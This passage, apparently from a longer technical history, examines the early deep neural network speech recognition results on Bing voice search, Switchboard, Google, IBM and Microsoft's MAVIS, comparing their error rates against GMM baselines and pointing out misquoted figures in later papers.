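Neither paper reports a word error rate for this test, and one can't be calculated exactly. It can be estimated roughly by assuming that every word has the same chance e of being wrong, independently of its neighbours, so that a query of 2.1 words is fully correct with probability (1 − e)^2.1. A sentence accuracy of 63.8% then corresponds to a word error rate of 19.3%, and 69.6% corresponds to 15.9%, a relative reduction of about 18%. Real errors cluster in bad recordings, and the formula ignores inserted words, so this shows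 only that the reduction in word errors was probably of a similar size. Dahl and colleagues say that sentence accuracy and word accuracy are highly correlated on queries this short.

### The result

The three GMM systems differed only in their training. The first used standard maximum likelihood (ML) training, and the other two added discriminative training, by MMI or MPE. All figures below are percentages of whole queries.

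| Acoustic model | Development accuracy | Test accuracy | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMM, ML training | 62.9% | 60.4% | 39.6% |
| GMM, MMI training | 65.1% | 62.8% | 37.2% |
| GMM, MPE training | 65.5% | 63.8% | 36.2% |
| Five-layer network, labels from the ML system | 70.3% | 68.4% | 31.6% |
| Five-layer network, final version | 71.8% | 69.6% | 30.4% |

The two headline percentages compare the same network with two different baselines. Error fell 5.8 points from the MPE system's 36.2%, a relative reduction of 16.0%, and 9.2 points from the ML system's 39.6%, a relative reduction of 23.2%. The 16% figure is the fairer one because discriminative training was already a standard part of a good GMM system. On the test set, that reduction means about 740 fewer failed queries, roughly 3,880 instead of 4,620.

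The network's lead was larger on the development set, where its error reduction relative to the MPE system was 18%. Dahl and colleagues had used that set to choose among many versions of the network, which tends to favour versions that happen to suit the set, so the test figure is more reliable.

Dahl and colleagues report that the gain is significant at the 1% level by McNemar's test. The test ignores the queries that both systems got right or both got wrong. If b is the number that only the network got right and c the number that only the GMM system got right, the statistic is

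(b − c)² / (b + c)

and it must exceed about 6.6 for significance at the 1% level. Here b − c is about 740. The sum b + c cannot be more than about 8,500, the total number of errors the two systems made, and even at that extreme the statistic would be about 64. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, though the test has no bearing on whether the GMM system was a good one.

The 16% reduction is also measured against a total that includes errors no acoustic model could have removed. About 6% of the test queries contained a word outside the vocabulary, which the recogniser could not output, so the highest possible accuracy was 94%. Without those queries, the avoidable error was 94 − 63.8 = 30.2 points for the MPE system and 94 − 69.6 = 24.4 points for the network, a reduction of 5.8 / 30.2, or about 19%. The same correction raises the reduction against the ML system from 23% to 27%.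 Neither corrected figure is comparable with the uncorrected percentages from other tests, but 19% is probably a better estimate of how much the new acoustic model improved on the part of the task it could affect.

The network needed much more computation to train than a GMM system, but it was not much slower to use. On an ordinary processor, the GMM system took 0.54 seconds to recognise each second of speech and the five-layer network took 0.67 seconds. Using a graphics processor to compute the network's outputs cut its time to 0.17 seconds. Both systems were fast enough for a live service, so the result interested product teams as well as researchers. Yu said in *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search*, Knies's article for Microsoft, that he did not sleep on the night he saw the error reduction and phoned a colleague in Beijing to describe it.

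### How strong was the GMM system?

A large gain over a weak GMM system would mean little. Dahl and colleagues tuned their GMM system on the development set and also had help with it from people who had no stake in the neural network. Patrick Nguyen, co-author of the earlier Microsoft system, prepared the data and supplied the maximum-likelihood baseline. Chaojun Liu, from Microsoft's speech product team, helped with the discriminative training.

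Dahl and colleagues conclude that their baseline "is not weak", mainly by comparing it with Zweig and Nguyen's earlier GMM baseline. The earlier system had a sentence error rate of 37.1%, or an accuracy of 62.9%, on the same 12,758 test utterances. (The ML system trained on 24 hours happens to have the same accuracy on the development set.) Zweig and Nguyen's system was trained on about 2,100 hours of speech, nearly 90 times as much as the small ML system, and used about 260,000 bell curves instead of about 18,000. Its accuracy was only 2.5 points higher than the small system's 60.4%.

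The comparison supports that conclusion for ML training, with some qualifications. Most of the extra speech had no careful transcript. After each query the application showed a list of guesses, and the engineers treated the one the user picked as the correct text. Zweig and Nguyen estimate that this was right about 90% of the time. A query could also enter the training set only if the existing recogniser had listed an acceptable answer, so the hardest queries were presumably underrepresented. The extra 2,000 hours were less useful than the same amount of carefully transcribed speech would have been. Dahl and colleagues also warn that the two set-ups may have differed in other ways. For instance, a different treatment of spellings such as "Wal-mart" could account for part of the 2.5-point gap.

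More importantly, the large system had only ML training. Zweig and Nguyen acknowledge that a discriminatively trained system would have been a better baseline, but they did not have one. MPE training added 3.4 points to the small system. The same gain would have brought the large system to about 66.3% and cut the network's relative advantage over it to about 10%. Nobody ran that experiment, but the calculation suggests that the network, trained on about one ninetieth as much speech, would still have outperformed the large system, though by less than 16%.

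The GMM baseline for the Bing task was probably a good ordinary system rather than the best that GMM engineers could build, although Dahl and colleagues call their baselines "strong". It used standard MFCC features, with the average of each feature subtracted to reduce differences between phones and microphones. Dahl and colleagues mention neither speaker adaptation nor discriminatively trained features. Clips under three seconds long would have provided little data for adaptation, but feature training could have helped. In IBM's broadcast news system, discriminative training of both features and model removed 21% of word errors on 50 hours of speech. On the Bing task, MPE training of the model alone removed about 9% of sentence errors, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

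Zweig and Nguyen's paper also gives an idea of how large 5.8 points was. It proposed a new model that scored whole words using the outputs of detectors for phones and longer units. The best version, which also trained the language model discriminatively, cut sentence error on the same test by 2.1 points, from 37.1% to 35.0%. Zweig and Nguyen worked at the same company, and their result came a year before the network's.

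### Later misquotations

*Representation Learning*, a broad review of deep learning by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), describes the Bing set as having "40 hours of speech", which is the total of the training (24 hours), development (6.5) and test (9.5) sets. The sentence before it gives 309 hours for Switchboard, which is the size of the training set alone, so a reader who compares the two numbers will think the Bing network had two-thirds more training speech than it did. The review also gives the improvement as "between 16% and 23%", which could look like a range of results from several tests but comes from comparing one network with two GMM systems.

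Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues make a larger mistake in *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. Their introduction mentions improvements on "Bing voice search data with about 300 hours of data" and a network with nine layers, but the paper they cite, by Seide, Li and Yu, is about Switchboard telephone conversations. They have merged two experiments and overstated the size of the Bing training set more than twelvefold. In the next paragraph they cite the same paper correctly, for 309 hours and 9,304 tied states.

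The 48-hour figure is correct, but it comes from a follow-up experiment that Yu, Deng and Dahl (2010) ran on the same task and reported in *Roles of Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*.

Microsoft's own publicity made the metric harder to follow. In 2013 Bing announced that deep neural networks, along with other changes to the system, had helped reduce the word error rate of its voice search on Windows phones by 15%. Knies reports that figure and, a few paragraphs later, the "16-percent error reduction" from the research paper, without mentioning that the second figure is for whole queries rather than words. The two figures use different measures and compare different pairs of systems several years apart, but they are close enough to look like the same result, first in the laboratory and then in the product.

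Even researchers at Microsoft used the voice search percentage as a benchmark for work that counted errors differently. Seide told Chang that when his group began testing on Switchboard, which is scored by word error rate, it hoped for relative gains like those from voice search, between 16% and 20%.

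## How large was the gain on telephone conversations?

The voice search result came from queries of about two words and only 24 hours of training speech. At Interspeech in Florence in August 2011, Seide and colleagues reported results for the same kind of model trained on 309 hours of telephone conversations. On their main test set, a seven-layer network cut the word error rate by about a third, from 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5%. The relative reduction was 22–28% on four other test sets, which resembled the training speech less closely.

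### The Switchboard recordings

Switchboard is a collection of about 2,400 telephone conversations that Texas Instruments recorded in 1990 and 1991 with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Godfrey and Holliman (1993), in *Switchboard-1 Release 2*, explain that a computerised operator phoned a second volunteer for each caller, suggested one of about 70 topics and recorded each speaker on a separate channel. The 543 speakers came from all over the United States. No two of them talked to each other more than once, and nobody got the same topic twice.

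People chatting with a stranger hesitate, interrupt each other and run their words together, and even human transcribers found the recordings difficult. According to OpenSLR, a public archive of speech resources, the first transcripts had an error rate above 10%. OpenSLR also lists about 3 million words in the collection, while the Bing training queries had roughly 67,000. Estimates of the collection's length range from 240 hours to the 309 hours that Seide and his co-authors used. Each speaker has a separate channel, so the total probably depends on how much silence engineers leave around each utterance.

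Researchers had been testing systems on Switchboard for years before 2011. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) report that word error rates on this kind of speech fell from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% for a Cambridge University system in 2000 and 15.2% for an IBM system in 2004. They cite an estimate of about 4% for human listeners. The test recordings changed, so these figures give only a rough trend. Saon and colleagues also credit the deep-network results of 2011 with making Switchboard the standard test for large-vocabulary recognition.

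Seide's group used two test sets from evaluations run by NIST. The older, Hub5'00, dates from 2000. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts* (2002) cover its 40 conversations, 20 from the Switchboard studies and 20 from CallHome, a collection of unscripted calls between native English speakers. The group used only the Switchboard half, which was easier and has 40 speakers and about 21,400 words. In the official results, NIST (2000) reported a word error rate of 25.4% for the Cambridge system on the two halves together. If the 19.3% that Saon and colleagues report is for the Switchboard half alone, the rate on CallHome must have been about 31%.

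The NIST results also show why nobody scored this task by whole utterances, the way Microsoft had scored voice search. The utterances averaged nearly ten words, and the Cambridge system made at least one mistake in 65% of them, although it got only about a quarter of the words wrong.

The newer test set, RT03S, dates from 2003. *2003 NIST Rich Transcription Evaluation Data* (Fiscus, Doddington and colleagues, 2007) describes the RT03S English telephone data as five-minute excerpts from 72 calls. Half are from Fisher, a later and much larger collection in which strangers again discussed an assigned topic, and half are from a collection of mobile-phone calls. The Fisher half, about three hours long, was the main test.

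### One change between the two systems

*Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, a follow-up paper by Seide, Li and colleagues (December 2011), gives the details of the comparison. Both systems represented each frame of speech with 13 PLP features and their first three derivatives, 52 numbers in all. HLDA, a linear projection, then reduced these to the 39 combinations that best separate the speech sounds. Both systems also used the same 9,304 senones, 58,000-word vocabulary and trigram language model, which had a perplexity of 84 on the test speech.

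The group trained the GMM system by maximum likelihood and then refined it with boosted MMI. Using more than 40 Gaussians per senone did not improve the maximum-likelihood version. The group then replaced the GMM scores with the network's outputs, divided by the priors, and left everything else unchanged. Both systems used the same training speech and language model, so the difference in word error rate comes from the change in acoustic scores.

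The language model used more data than the 309 hours, however. The group trained it on transcripts of 2,000 hours of Fisher calls and combined it with a model of written text. This favours neither system, but both would probably have made more errors if the language model had been trained only on the Switchboard transcripts.

Moving from 24 hours of speech to 309 was also a computing problem. Seide's group could not usefully split minibatches of about 1,000 frames across several servers, so they used one or two graphics processors in a single machine. The second processor made training only 25% faster. Training also required the frames in random order, but the training set did not fit in memory, so the program shuffled the speech within a moving window of 48 hours. Training the final network took about 20 passes through the speech, or around 30 days.

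### The results

The table gives word error rates on five test sets, as reported in a two-page summary that Seide and colleagues published in 2012. Both systems recognised each recording in a single pass, without adapting to the speaker.

| Test set | GMM system | Network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher calls (RT03S) | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Switchboard calls (Hub5'00) | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
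| Mobile-phone calls (RT03S) | 37.6% | 27.5% | 27% |
| Voicemail | 30.8% | 22.9% | 26% |
| Teleconferences | 33.9% | 24.4% | 28% |

The number of wrong words on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00 fell from about 5,050 to 3,450. The gain was twice the 16% from voice search, though that figure measured errors in whole queries rather than words, and it was well above what Seide had hoped for. He told Chang that the training program produced a slightly better model every few hours and that he kept testing the latest one until the gain settled above 30%.

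The last three rows are for speech that differs from the training set. The mobile calls came over different phones and networks, a voicemail has only one speaker, and the teleconference recordings had a wider range of frequencies than a telephone line carries. These sets were an important check because a network with 45 million weights might have learned peculiarities of the Switchboard calls that don't help with other speech. The relative reductions are smaller on these sets, mainly because the GMM system made more errors to begin with. A second voicemail set, not in the table, had the smallest relative reduction, 22%. The network cut the word error rate by 10.1 percentage points on mobile calls, 7.9 on voicemail and 9.5 on teleconferences, compared with 8.9 on the Fisher calls and 7.5 on Hub5'00.

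### A single pass against many

A reduction of a third from one change was much larger than speech researchers were used to. *Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW* (Stolcke, Chen and colleagues, 2006) describes more typical gains, which a team of 18 people at three institutions made on a strong recogniser for telephone speech. Adding features that detect whether the vocal cords are vibrating cut word errors by about 2%. A language model that used grammar cut them by 5% on the 2004 evaluation calls. The largest gain, just under 10%, came from adding features computed by neural networks, each with one very wide hidden layer.

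These gains were made with a recogniser that already used an elaborate decoding procedure. It ran two chains of decoding steps, one using MFCC features and the other PLP. At most steps it adapted its acoustic model to the latest output of the other chain, and at the end it combined three sets of results. The procedure could take up to 20 seconds of computing for each second of speech.

Seide's group had built a system of this kind, their best GMM system. They trained it on 2,000 hours of Fisher calls, compared with 309 hours for the network. It normalised for vocal tract length, adapted to each speaker with MLLR, and used ROVER, a NIST method that combines the outputs of several recognisers by voting on each word. It had about 102 million parameters, more than twice as many as the network. Its word error rate was 18.6% on the Fisher test calls and 17.1% on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00.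 The network reached 18.5% and 16.1% in one pass.

The old system still did better on mobile-phone calls, with an error rate of 25.2% against the network's 27.5%. Adaptation helps most when the speech differs from the training set, and the larger training set was probably also more varied. The network matched the old system on the other two of the three sets for which the group gives results.

The comparison still impressed specialists, because replacing one component had reduced errors about as much as years of refinements and a much larger training set. Single-pass recognition also suits services that cannot keep samples of their users' voices for privacy reasons. In the abstract of his talk *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) called the improvement "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field. He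 was judging his own work, but none of the individual gains that Stolcke and colleagues report is nearly as large.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The Hub5'00 figures are less reliable than the Fisher figures because Seide's group used Hub5'00 to develop the system. After the first paper, the group also learned that 36 of the 40 Hub5'00 speakers appear in the training set, in other conversations. Both systems were trained on those speakers, but a large network might have benefited more from the overlap. The Fisher calls served only for evaluation and share no speakers with the training set. The relative error reduction on them was almost the same, so neither problem seems to have inflated the Hub5'00 gain much.

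The GMM system was a sound baseline but not the strongest possible. It used discriminative training for its bell curves but not for its input features. Saon and colleagues name discriminative training of the features, known as fMPE, as one of two main reasons for IBM's 2004 result. The baseline also lacked speaker adaptation, which helped GMMs more than it helped the network. When the group adapted both systems to the speakers in Hub5'00, the network's reduction in word error shrank from 32% to 24%.

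Other laboratories had already reported lower error rates on telephone conversations. Seide's group put them at around 17–18% for systems trained on 2,000 hours of speech and tested on newer but similar test sets. For example, the system of Stolcke and colleagues scored 17.5% on calls from the 2004 evaluation, and IBM's 15.2% is from the same evaluation. None of these figures is for the Fisher calls on which the network scored 18.5%, so the comparison is indirect.

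The actual gap was probably larger than one point. One of Stolcke and colleagues' simpler models had an error rate of 22.4% on the 2004 calls and 23.1% on those from 2003, so the two sets were about equally hard. But the Fisher half of the 2003 set was much easier than the mobile half: Seide's adapted GMM system had error rates of 18.6% and 25.2% on them. If the 23.1% covers both halves, the Fisher calls were also easier than the 2004 calls, and the best older systems would probably have scored well below 17.5% on them. In 2011 the network was still a few points behind the best recognisers in the world, but it used less than a sixth of the speech and a far simpler procedure.

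### Wrong frames and right words

The network's first choice of senone was wrong for nearly 60% of frames, yet the recogniser got more than 80% of the words right. One reason is that choosing the exact senone out of 9,304 is much harder than recognising the sound. The vowel in "cat" may have one senone after a "k" and another after a "p", and the two sound very similar. When Maas, Qi and colleagues studied later networks on Switchboard in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014), they therefore separated the frames where the network chose a state of the right phone from those where it chose a different phone. Some errors are only differences in timing. Forced alignment puts the boundary between two states at a particular frame, and a network that puts it one frame later gets that frame wrong, even though it has identified the right states in the right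 order.

The decoder also does not rely on the network's first choice. It uses the scores of all the senones that a candidate word needs and combines them over the whole word. Suppose someone says "cat", and the "k" lasts five frames and the vowel seven. The final "t" is the same for all the candidates and can be left out. With invented figures, and assuming that all the senones are equally common, the network might give these probabilities in every frame:

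| | Senones for "cat" | Senones for "pat" | Senones for "cut" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 5 consonant frames | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Each of 7 vowel frames | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

In all seven vowel frames, the network gives the vowel senone for "pat" the highest probability, so it misclassifies 7 of 12 frames, or 58%. Over those seven frames, "pat" leads "cat" by a factor of (0.4 / 0.3)^7, or about 7.5. But "pat" also requires the consonant to be a "p", and over the five consonant frames "cat" leads by 5^5, or 3,125, which puts "cat" ahead overall by more than 400 to 1. "Cat" leads "cut" by 6^7, or about 280,000 to 1, because the network consistently gives the wrong vowel a low probability. The decoder then combines these acoustic scores with the language model's probabilities.

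A lower frame error rate does not guarantee a lower word error rate, and Maas and colleagues call the relationship between the two complex. A network could get more frames right by choosing better among near-identical senones without correcting any words. Frame errors cause word errors when they favour the same wrong word for many frames in a row.

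## Did the gain hold against the strongest older systems?

The GMM systems in the Bing and Switchboard tests used discriminative training but lacked the speaker adaptation that was standard in the best recognisers of the time. In November 2012 Hinton and colleagues reported those two tests alongside two from Google and one from IBM. Deep neural networks made fewer errors on all five tasks, with reductions of 16–33% compared with the older systems without speaker adaptation, but only 7–9% compared with the two that had it.

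| Task | Hours of training speech | GMM error | Network error | Relative reduction | Discriminative training of the GMM system | Speaker adaptation of the GMM system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard network, Fisher calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% | Model | No |
| Switchboard network, Hub5'00 | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% | Model | No |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 (GMM: far more) | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% | Model | No |
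| Bing voice search (whole queries) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% | Model | No |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% | Model | Yes |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% | Features and model | Yes |

The amount of training speech does not explain the order of the rows, since the largest gain came with 309 hours and the smaller ones with 24 to 5,870 hours. Speaker adaptation fits the pattern better. But the tasks also differed in recordings, network size and label quality, so the table can't show how much of the difference adaptation caused.

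### Google's two tests

Google Voice Input transcribes searches, text messages, emails and commands spoken into phones. Jaitly and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 2,560 units on about 5,870 hours of this speech, 19 times as much as the Switchboard network had. The network's word error rate was 12.3%, compared with 16.0% for Google's best GMM system, which was trained on much more speech. Nobody reported results for a GMM system trained on the same 5,870 hours. It would presumably have made more errors than the full-size system, so the 23% reduction probably understates the effect of changing the model alone.

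The network did benefit indirectly from the larger collection, however. Most of the training recordings had no human transcript, so the older system transcribed them, a filter selected transcripts by that system's confidence, and the same system assigned a senone to every frame. On test recordings transcribed by people, the network was more accurate than the system that had produced its labels. One plausible reason is that the filter removed many of the bad transcripts and the remaining mistakes were too inconsistent for the network to learn.

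Training was too slow to allow much tuning. One pass through the speech took about 13 days on a graphics processor, and the team chose the number and size of the layers from experiments on broadcast news. They also had to change how the network's outputs became HMM scores. Subtracting the full logarithm of each senone's prior gave poor results on this task, so the decoder used

log p(q | x_t) − λ · log p(q)

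and the team searched for the value of λ that worked best, together with the weight on the language model.

The language model helps less on YouTube videos because what people say is harder to predict, so more depends on the acoustic model. The GMM system for this task was trained on 1,400 hours of speech and had many more refinements than the one for Voice Input. Its engineers adapted the features to each speaker during both training and recognition, and applied both fMLLR and MLLR to every test recording. Its word error rate was still 52.3%. The network reduced this to 47.6%. The drop of 4.7 points was larger than the 3.7 points on Voice Input, but the relative reduction was only 9% because the starting rate was so high.

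The YouTube network took speaker-adapted features as input, so a complete GMM system still had to recognise each recording first.

The network's small size may also have limited the gain to 9%. The network needed an output for each of the GMM system's 17,552 senones. To limit the computation needed for training, Jaitly and colleagues used 2,000 units in the first hidden layer and 1,000 in each of the other three, far fewer than the Switchboard network had. A larger network might have done better on YouTube, but the Google team did not test one.

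### IBM's broadcast news test

The smallest gain was on English broadcast news, in a 2011 test by Tara Sainath and others at IBM. They trained on 50 hours of speech, and their GMM system had 50,000 Gaussians for 2,220 senones. It used IBM's full recipe of vocal tract normalisation, speaker adaptation, and discriminative training of both features and model.

IBM's network had six hidden layers of 1,024 units. Its input was nine frames of the same speaker-adapted, discriminatively trained features, so it started with most of the benefit of IBM's earlier work. Unlike the Bing and Switchboard networks, it was then trained further with a whole-sequence criterion. Its word error rate was 17.5%, compared with 18.8% for the GMM system.

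Measured against the same GMM system with speaker-adapted features only, the network's reduction would have been 29% instead of 7%.

A related IBM experiment put both sides through the same stages of refinement. The researchers trained a deep network to classify frames into 384 states, used a second network to compress its 384 outputs to 40 numbers, and gave those numbers to an ordinary GMM system as features. They then refined this system with the same steps as the one with standard features. The word error rates on 50 hours were:

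| Stage of the GMM system | Standard features | Deep-network features | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-adapted features | 24.8% | 20.6% | 17% |
| + discriminative training of the features | 20.7% | 19.0% | 8% |
| + discriminative training of the model | 19.6% | 18.1% | 8% |
| + MLLR adaptation | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

Discriminative feature training alone removed more than half of the deep networks' relative advantage. A deep network trained to tell states apart does much of what this training does, so the two methods partly replace each other.

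### What the deep layers learned unaided

Seide and colleagues studied this overlap on Switchboard. They started from plain PLP features and added the standard GMM techniques one at a time to three acoustic models: a GMM system, a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units, and a network with seven such layers. The word error rates below are for the Switchboard half of Hub5'00, with the relative change from the previous step in brackets.

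| Technique added | GMM system | One hidden layer | Seven hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 24.1% | 17.0% |
| HLDA projection | 26.5% (−8%) | 24.2% (0%) | 17.1% (+1%) |
| Discriminative training | 23.6% (−11%) | – | – |
| Vocal tract normalisation | 21.5% (−9%) | 22.5% (−7%) | 16.8% (−2%) |
| Speaker transform of the features | 20.4% (−5%) | 21.5% (−4%) | 16.4% (−2%) |

The four techniques together removed 29% of the GMM system's errors but only about 4% of the deep network's, so the deep network's advantage fell from 41% in the top row to 20% in the bottom one. The 24% given earlier for Switchboard is for a later version of the network with better labels and fewer weights. The shallow network began 16% ahead of the GMM system and finished 5% behind it, the same pattern as the hybrids of the 1990s.

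HLDA did not help the networks because it only multiplies each frame x by a fixed matrix A. The first hidden layer then multiplies the result by its own weights W. Since W(Ax) = (WA)x, a network that receives all 52 numbers can learn the combined matrix WA directly. The projection can only discard information, which may be why it made the deep network very slightly worse. Discriminative training has no separate row for the networks because frame-by-frame training already trains them to distinguish senones.

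Vocal tract normalisation cut the shallow network's errors by 7% and the deep network's by 2%, a result Seide and colleagues had not expected. With both networks, the recogniser tried 20 ways of stretching the frequency axis for each speaker in a conversation, by factors from 0.8 to 1.18, and kept the one with the highest score. The researchers concluded that the deep network had, to a significant degree, learned to recognise sounds regardless of the length of the speaker's vocal tract. When they chose the stretching factors with the GMM system instead, the deep network gained nothing.

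The learning was incomplete, however, since vocal tract normalisation still reduced the deep network's errors on the Fisher calls by 5%, a little more than half the reduction it gave the GMM system. Hinton and colleagues mention a similar result on TIMIT, where speaker-dependent, discriminatively trained input features did little to improve a deep network. They too suggest that the hidden layers were already removing differences between speakers.

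The transform in the last row of the table is fMLLR for the GMM system. For the networks, Seide and colleagues estimated a transform of the same form by backpropagation, using the network's own first transcript as labels. The deep network gained only 2% from its own transform but 5% from the GMM system's. Seide and colleagues wondered whether backpropagation still worked well through so many layers.

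Some differences between speakers remained for adaptation to correct, probably because the network sees only 11 frames at a time, while adaptation can use everything the speaker says in the conversation. Adding both kinds of adaptation to the final network reduced its word error rate on the Fisher calls from 18.5% to 16.9%. It then made 9% fewer errors than Microsoft's best GMM system, which was trained on more than six times as much speech.

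In their 2013 paper *Sequence-discriminative training of deep neural networks*, Veselý, Ghoshal and colleagues independently tested a neural network against a stronger adapted baseline. They trained a GMM system and a six-layer network on the same speaker-adapted features from about 300 hours of Switchboard speech. On the Switchboard half of Hub5'00, the GMM system had a word error rate of 18.6%, compared with 20.4% for Microsoft's adapted GMM system. The network's rate was 14.2%, a reduction of 24% from the 18.6% baseline. On a separate test set from 2001, the rates were 24.6% for the GMM system and 19.8% for the network, a reduction of 20%. The researchers used Kaldi, a free toolkit, and published their scripts.

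With both systems adapted to the speaker, a deep network on Switchboard still made at least a fifth fewer errors, so speaker adaptation alone is unlikely to explain the small gains on YouTube and broadcast news. IBM's baseline also had discriminatively trained features, which Veselý and colleagues' baseline lacked, and IBM's network was smaller and was trained on a sixth as much speech. The published results do not separate the effects of these differences.

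### A better old system also helped the new one

A strong GMM system was harder to beat, but it also supplied better labels for training the network, which had already helped on Bing. Better labels were one reason IBM put so much effort into its GMM system before training any network.

Seide and colleagues, like the Bing team, later realigned the Switchboard training speech with their own network and continued training. Without new speech or a larger network, the word error rate fell from 17.1% to 16.4% on Hub5'00 and from 19.6% to 18.6% on the Fisher calls. One percentage point of the final gain on the Fisher calls thus came from correcting the labels that the older model had provided.

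### Training on whole sequences

The comparisons on Bing and Switchboard were uneven in one respect that favoured the older model. The GMM systems had discriminative training, while the networks had learned only to label single frames. Applying the same criteria to a network changes one quantity. In frame-by-frame training, the derivative of the loss at output j is p_j − d_j, the network's probability for senone j minus its label. With the MMI criterion it becomes

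κ · (γ_j − d_j)

Here κ is a constant that scales down the acoustic scores. The new term γ_j is the probability that senone j is active at this frame, taking into account all the sentences in the lattice of likely alternatives and the language model's probability for each.

Suppose the network gives the "k" of "cat" a probability of only 0.5, but every sentence in the lattice has "cat" at that point, with the same timing. Then γ is 1 for the "k" and the derivative is zero. The frame doesn't affect training because the mistake could not change the transcript. If sentences with "pat" have 30% of the probability, γ is 0.7 for the "k" and 0.3 for the "p", and training raises the first score and lowers the second. Frame-by-frame training would treat both cases the same way.

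Veselý and colleagues compared four sequence-training criteria on Switchboard and found little difference between them. The best was state-level minimum Bayes risk (sMBR), which maximises the expected number of correctly labelled frames over the sentences in the lattice. It lowered the network's error rate on Hub5'00 from 14.2% to 12.6%, so the rate was 32% lower than the GMM system's, up from 24% lower. On average, the four criteria gave a 7–9% gain over frame-by-frame training. In smaller trials with 110 hours of speech, realigning the speech with the network gave about half of the improvement from MMI, so part of the benefit may come from better labels.

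At IBM, Kingsbury, Sainath and Soltau (2012), in *Scalable minimum Bayes risk training of deep neural network acoustic models*, reduced word error by 7–13% on Switchboard and on noisy recordings of Levantine Arabic. Training took a lot of computation because the program had to process a lattice for every utterance, so they spread the work over many machines, using a method 5.5 times as fast as ordinary gradient descent. Their best network had a word error rate of 16.4% on the Fisher calls.

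Google's gains were much smaller. MMI training lowered the error rate from 12.3% to 12.2% on Voice Input and from 47.6% to 47.1% on YouTube. Jaitly and colleagues do not explain the difference, but machine-made transcripts may be the cause, because MMI training favours the correct sentence over its rivals and so depends heavily on accurate transcripts.

Researchers later trained networks on whole sequences from the start. Povey, Peddinti and colleagues (2016), in *Purely Sequence-Trained Neural Networks for ASR Based on Lattice-Free MMI*, report about 8% fewer errors across five tasks than with frame-by-frame training followed by sMBR. In *Comparison of Lattice-Free and Lattice-Based* (2019), however, sMBR with lattices still gave the lowest error rates.

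### Combining the two systems

Google and IBM also tested whether combining the older model with the network would reduce errors further. Jaitly and colleagues merged the outputs of the network and the GMM system with a segmental conditional random field, a type of whole-word model that Zweig and Nguyen had tried on Bing voice search. The error rate fell from 12.2% to 11.8% on Voice Input and from 47.1% to 46.2% on YouTube. These gains were larger than those from MMI training, which suggests that the two systems made partly different mistakes. Together, MMI training and the combination increased the error reduction relative to the GMM system alone from 23% to 26% on Voice Input and from 9% to 12% on YouTube.

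On IBM's 50 hours of broadcast news, combining the GMM system that used deep-network features with the standard GMM system lowered the error rate from 17.5% to 16.4%. This 1.1-point gain was almost as large as the 1.3-point gain from the deep-network features alone, but it required running two complete recognisers on every recording.

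## Did the gain carry over to Microsoft's MAVIS service?

Most tests of the new acoustic model used recordings that resembled the training speech. Microsoft had trained the acoustic models for its Audio Video Indexing Service (MAVIS) only on telephone calls, but the service had to handle whatever customers uploaded, from legislative hearings to demonstrations of open-heart surgery. *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Audio Indexing of Real-Life Data* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2012) reported tests of a deep network on 54 hours of such recordings. The network made 25% fewer word errors than a discriminatively trained GMM system when neither adapted to the recording. In service, however, MAVIS adapted its GMM system to each speaker, and against that stronger system the reduction was 18%.

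### What MAVIS did with a file

With MAVIS, people could type a word or phrase and get links that each started a recording at the moment someone said it. In Chang's *MAVIS Unlocks Spoken Words* (2011), Behrooz Chitsaz of Microsoft Research recalls a request from the state of Washington, which had digitised tapes of its House of Representatives from the 1970s and 1980s but did not know what was on them. By May 2011 Microsoft was running trials with the archives of three US states, the US Department of Energy, the British Library and the physics laboratory CERN. The service also produced captions and keywords, according to Microsoft Research's project page, and in September 2014 it became the Azure Media Services Indexer, part of Microsoft's cloud platform.

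Customers uploaded their files to Microsoft's servers for speech recognition and then searched the results on their own computers. Many organisations already had a search engine, but few had enough computers to recognise the speech in a backlog of hundreds or thousands of hours of recordings.

The servers processed each file in two phases. In the first, they did two jobs in parallel. One was to take keywords from the information supplied with the file, send them to a web search engine, and use the pages it found to add likely words to the dictionary and extend the language model. A video about heart surgery, for example, might bring in the names of valves and instruments. The other was to recognise the speech a first time, which divided the recording into segments and let the program adapt the acoustic model to the speaker. In the second phase, the servers recognised the recording again with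 the updated models and kept many more alternatives than a transcript would need.

The output was a lattice of possible words, each with a time and a probability. Frank Seide gave Chang the example of a speaker who says "Crimean War" and a recogniser that ranks "crime in a war" higher. A search of the lattice can still find the phrase, even though it is missing from the best transcript. Seide said that indexing lattices instead of transcripts had improved document retrieval by 30–60% for phrases and by more than 200% for queries of several words or phrases. MAVIS could therefore be useful even with error rates that make a transcript hard to read. Word error rates are also only weakly related to the quality of search results, since people tend to search for rare words. Li and colleagues reported word error rates anyway because they were testing the acoustic model.

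Microsoft announced on 14 June 2012 that it was updating MAVIS with deep neural networks. Knies (2012), in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, called this the first time any company had released a commercial product with speech recognition based on such networks. Google replaced part of the speech system on its Android phones with a deep network for a release that July, according to MIT Technology Review's *Deep Learning* (2013).

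### The test on real recordings

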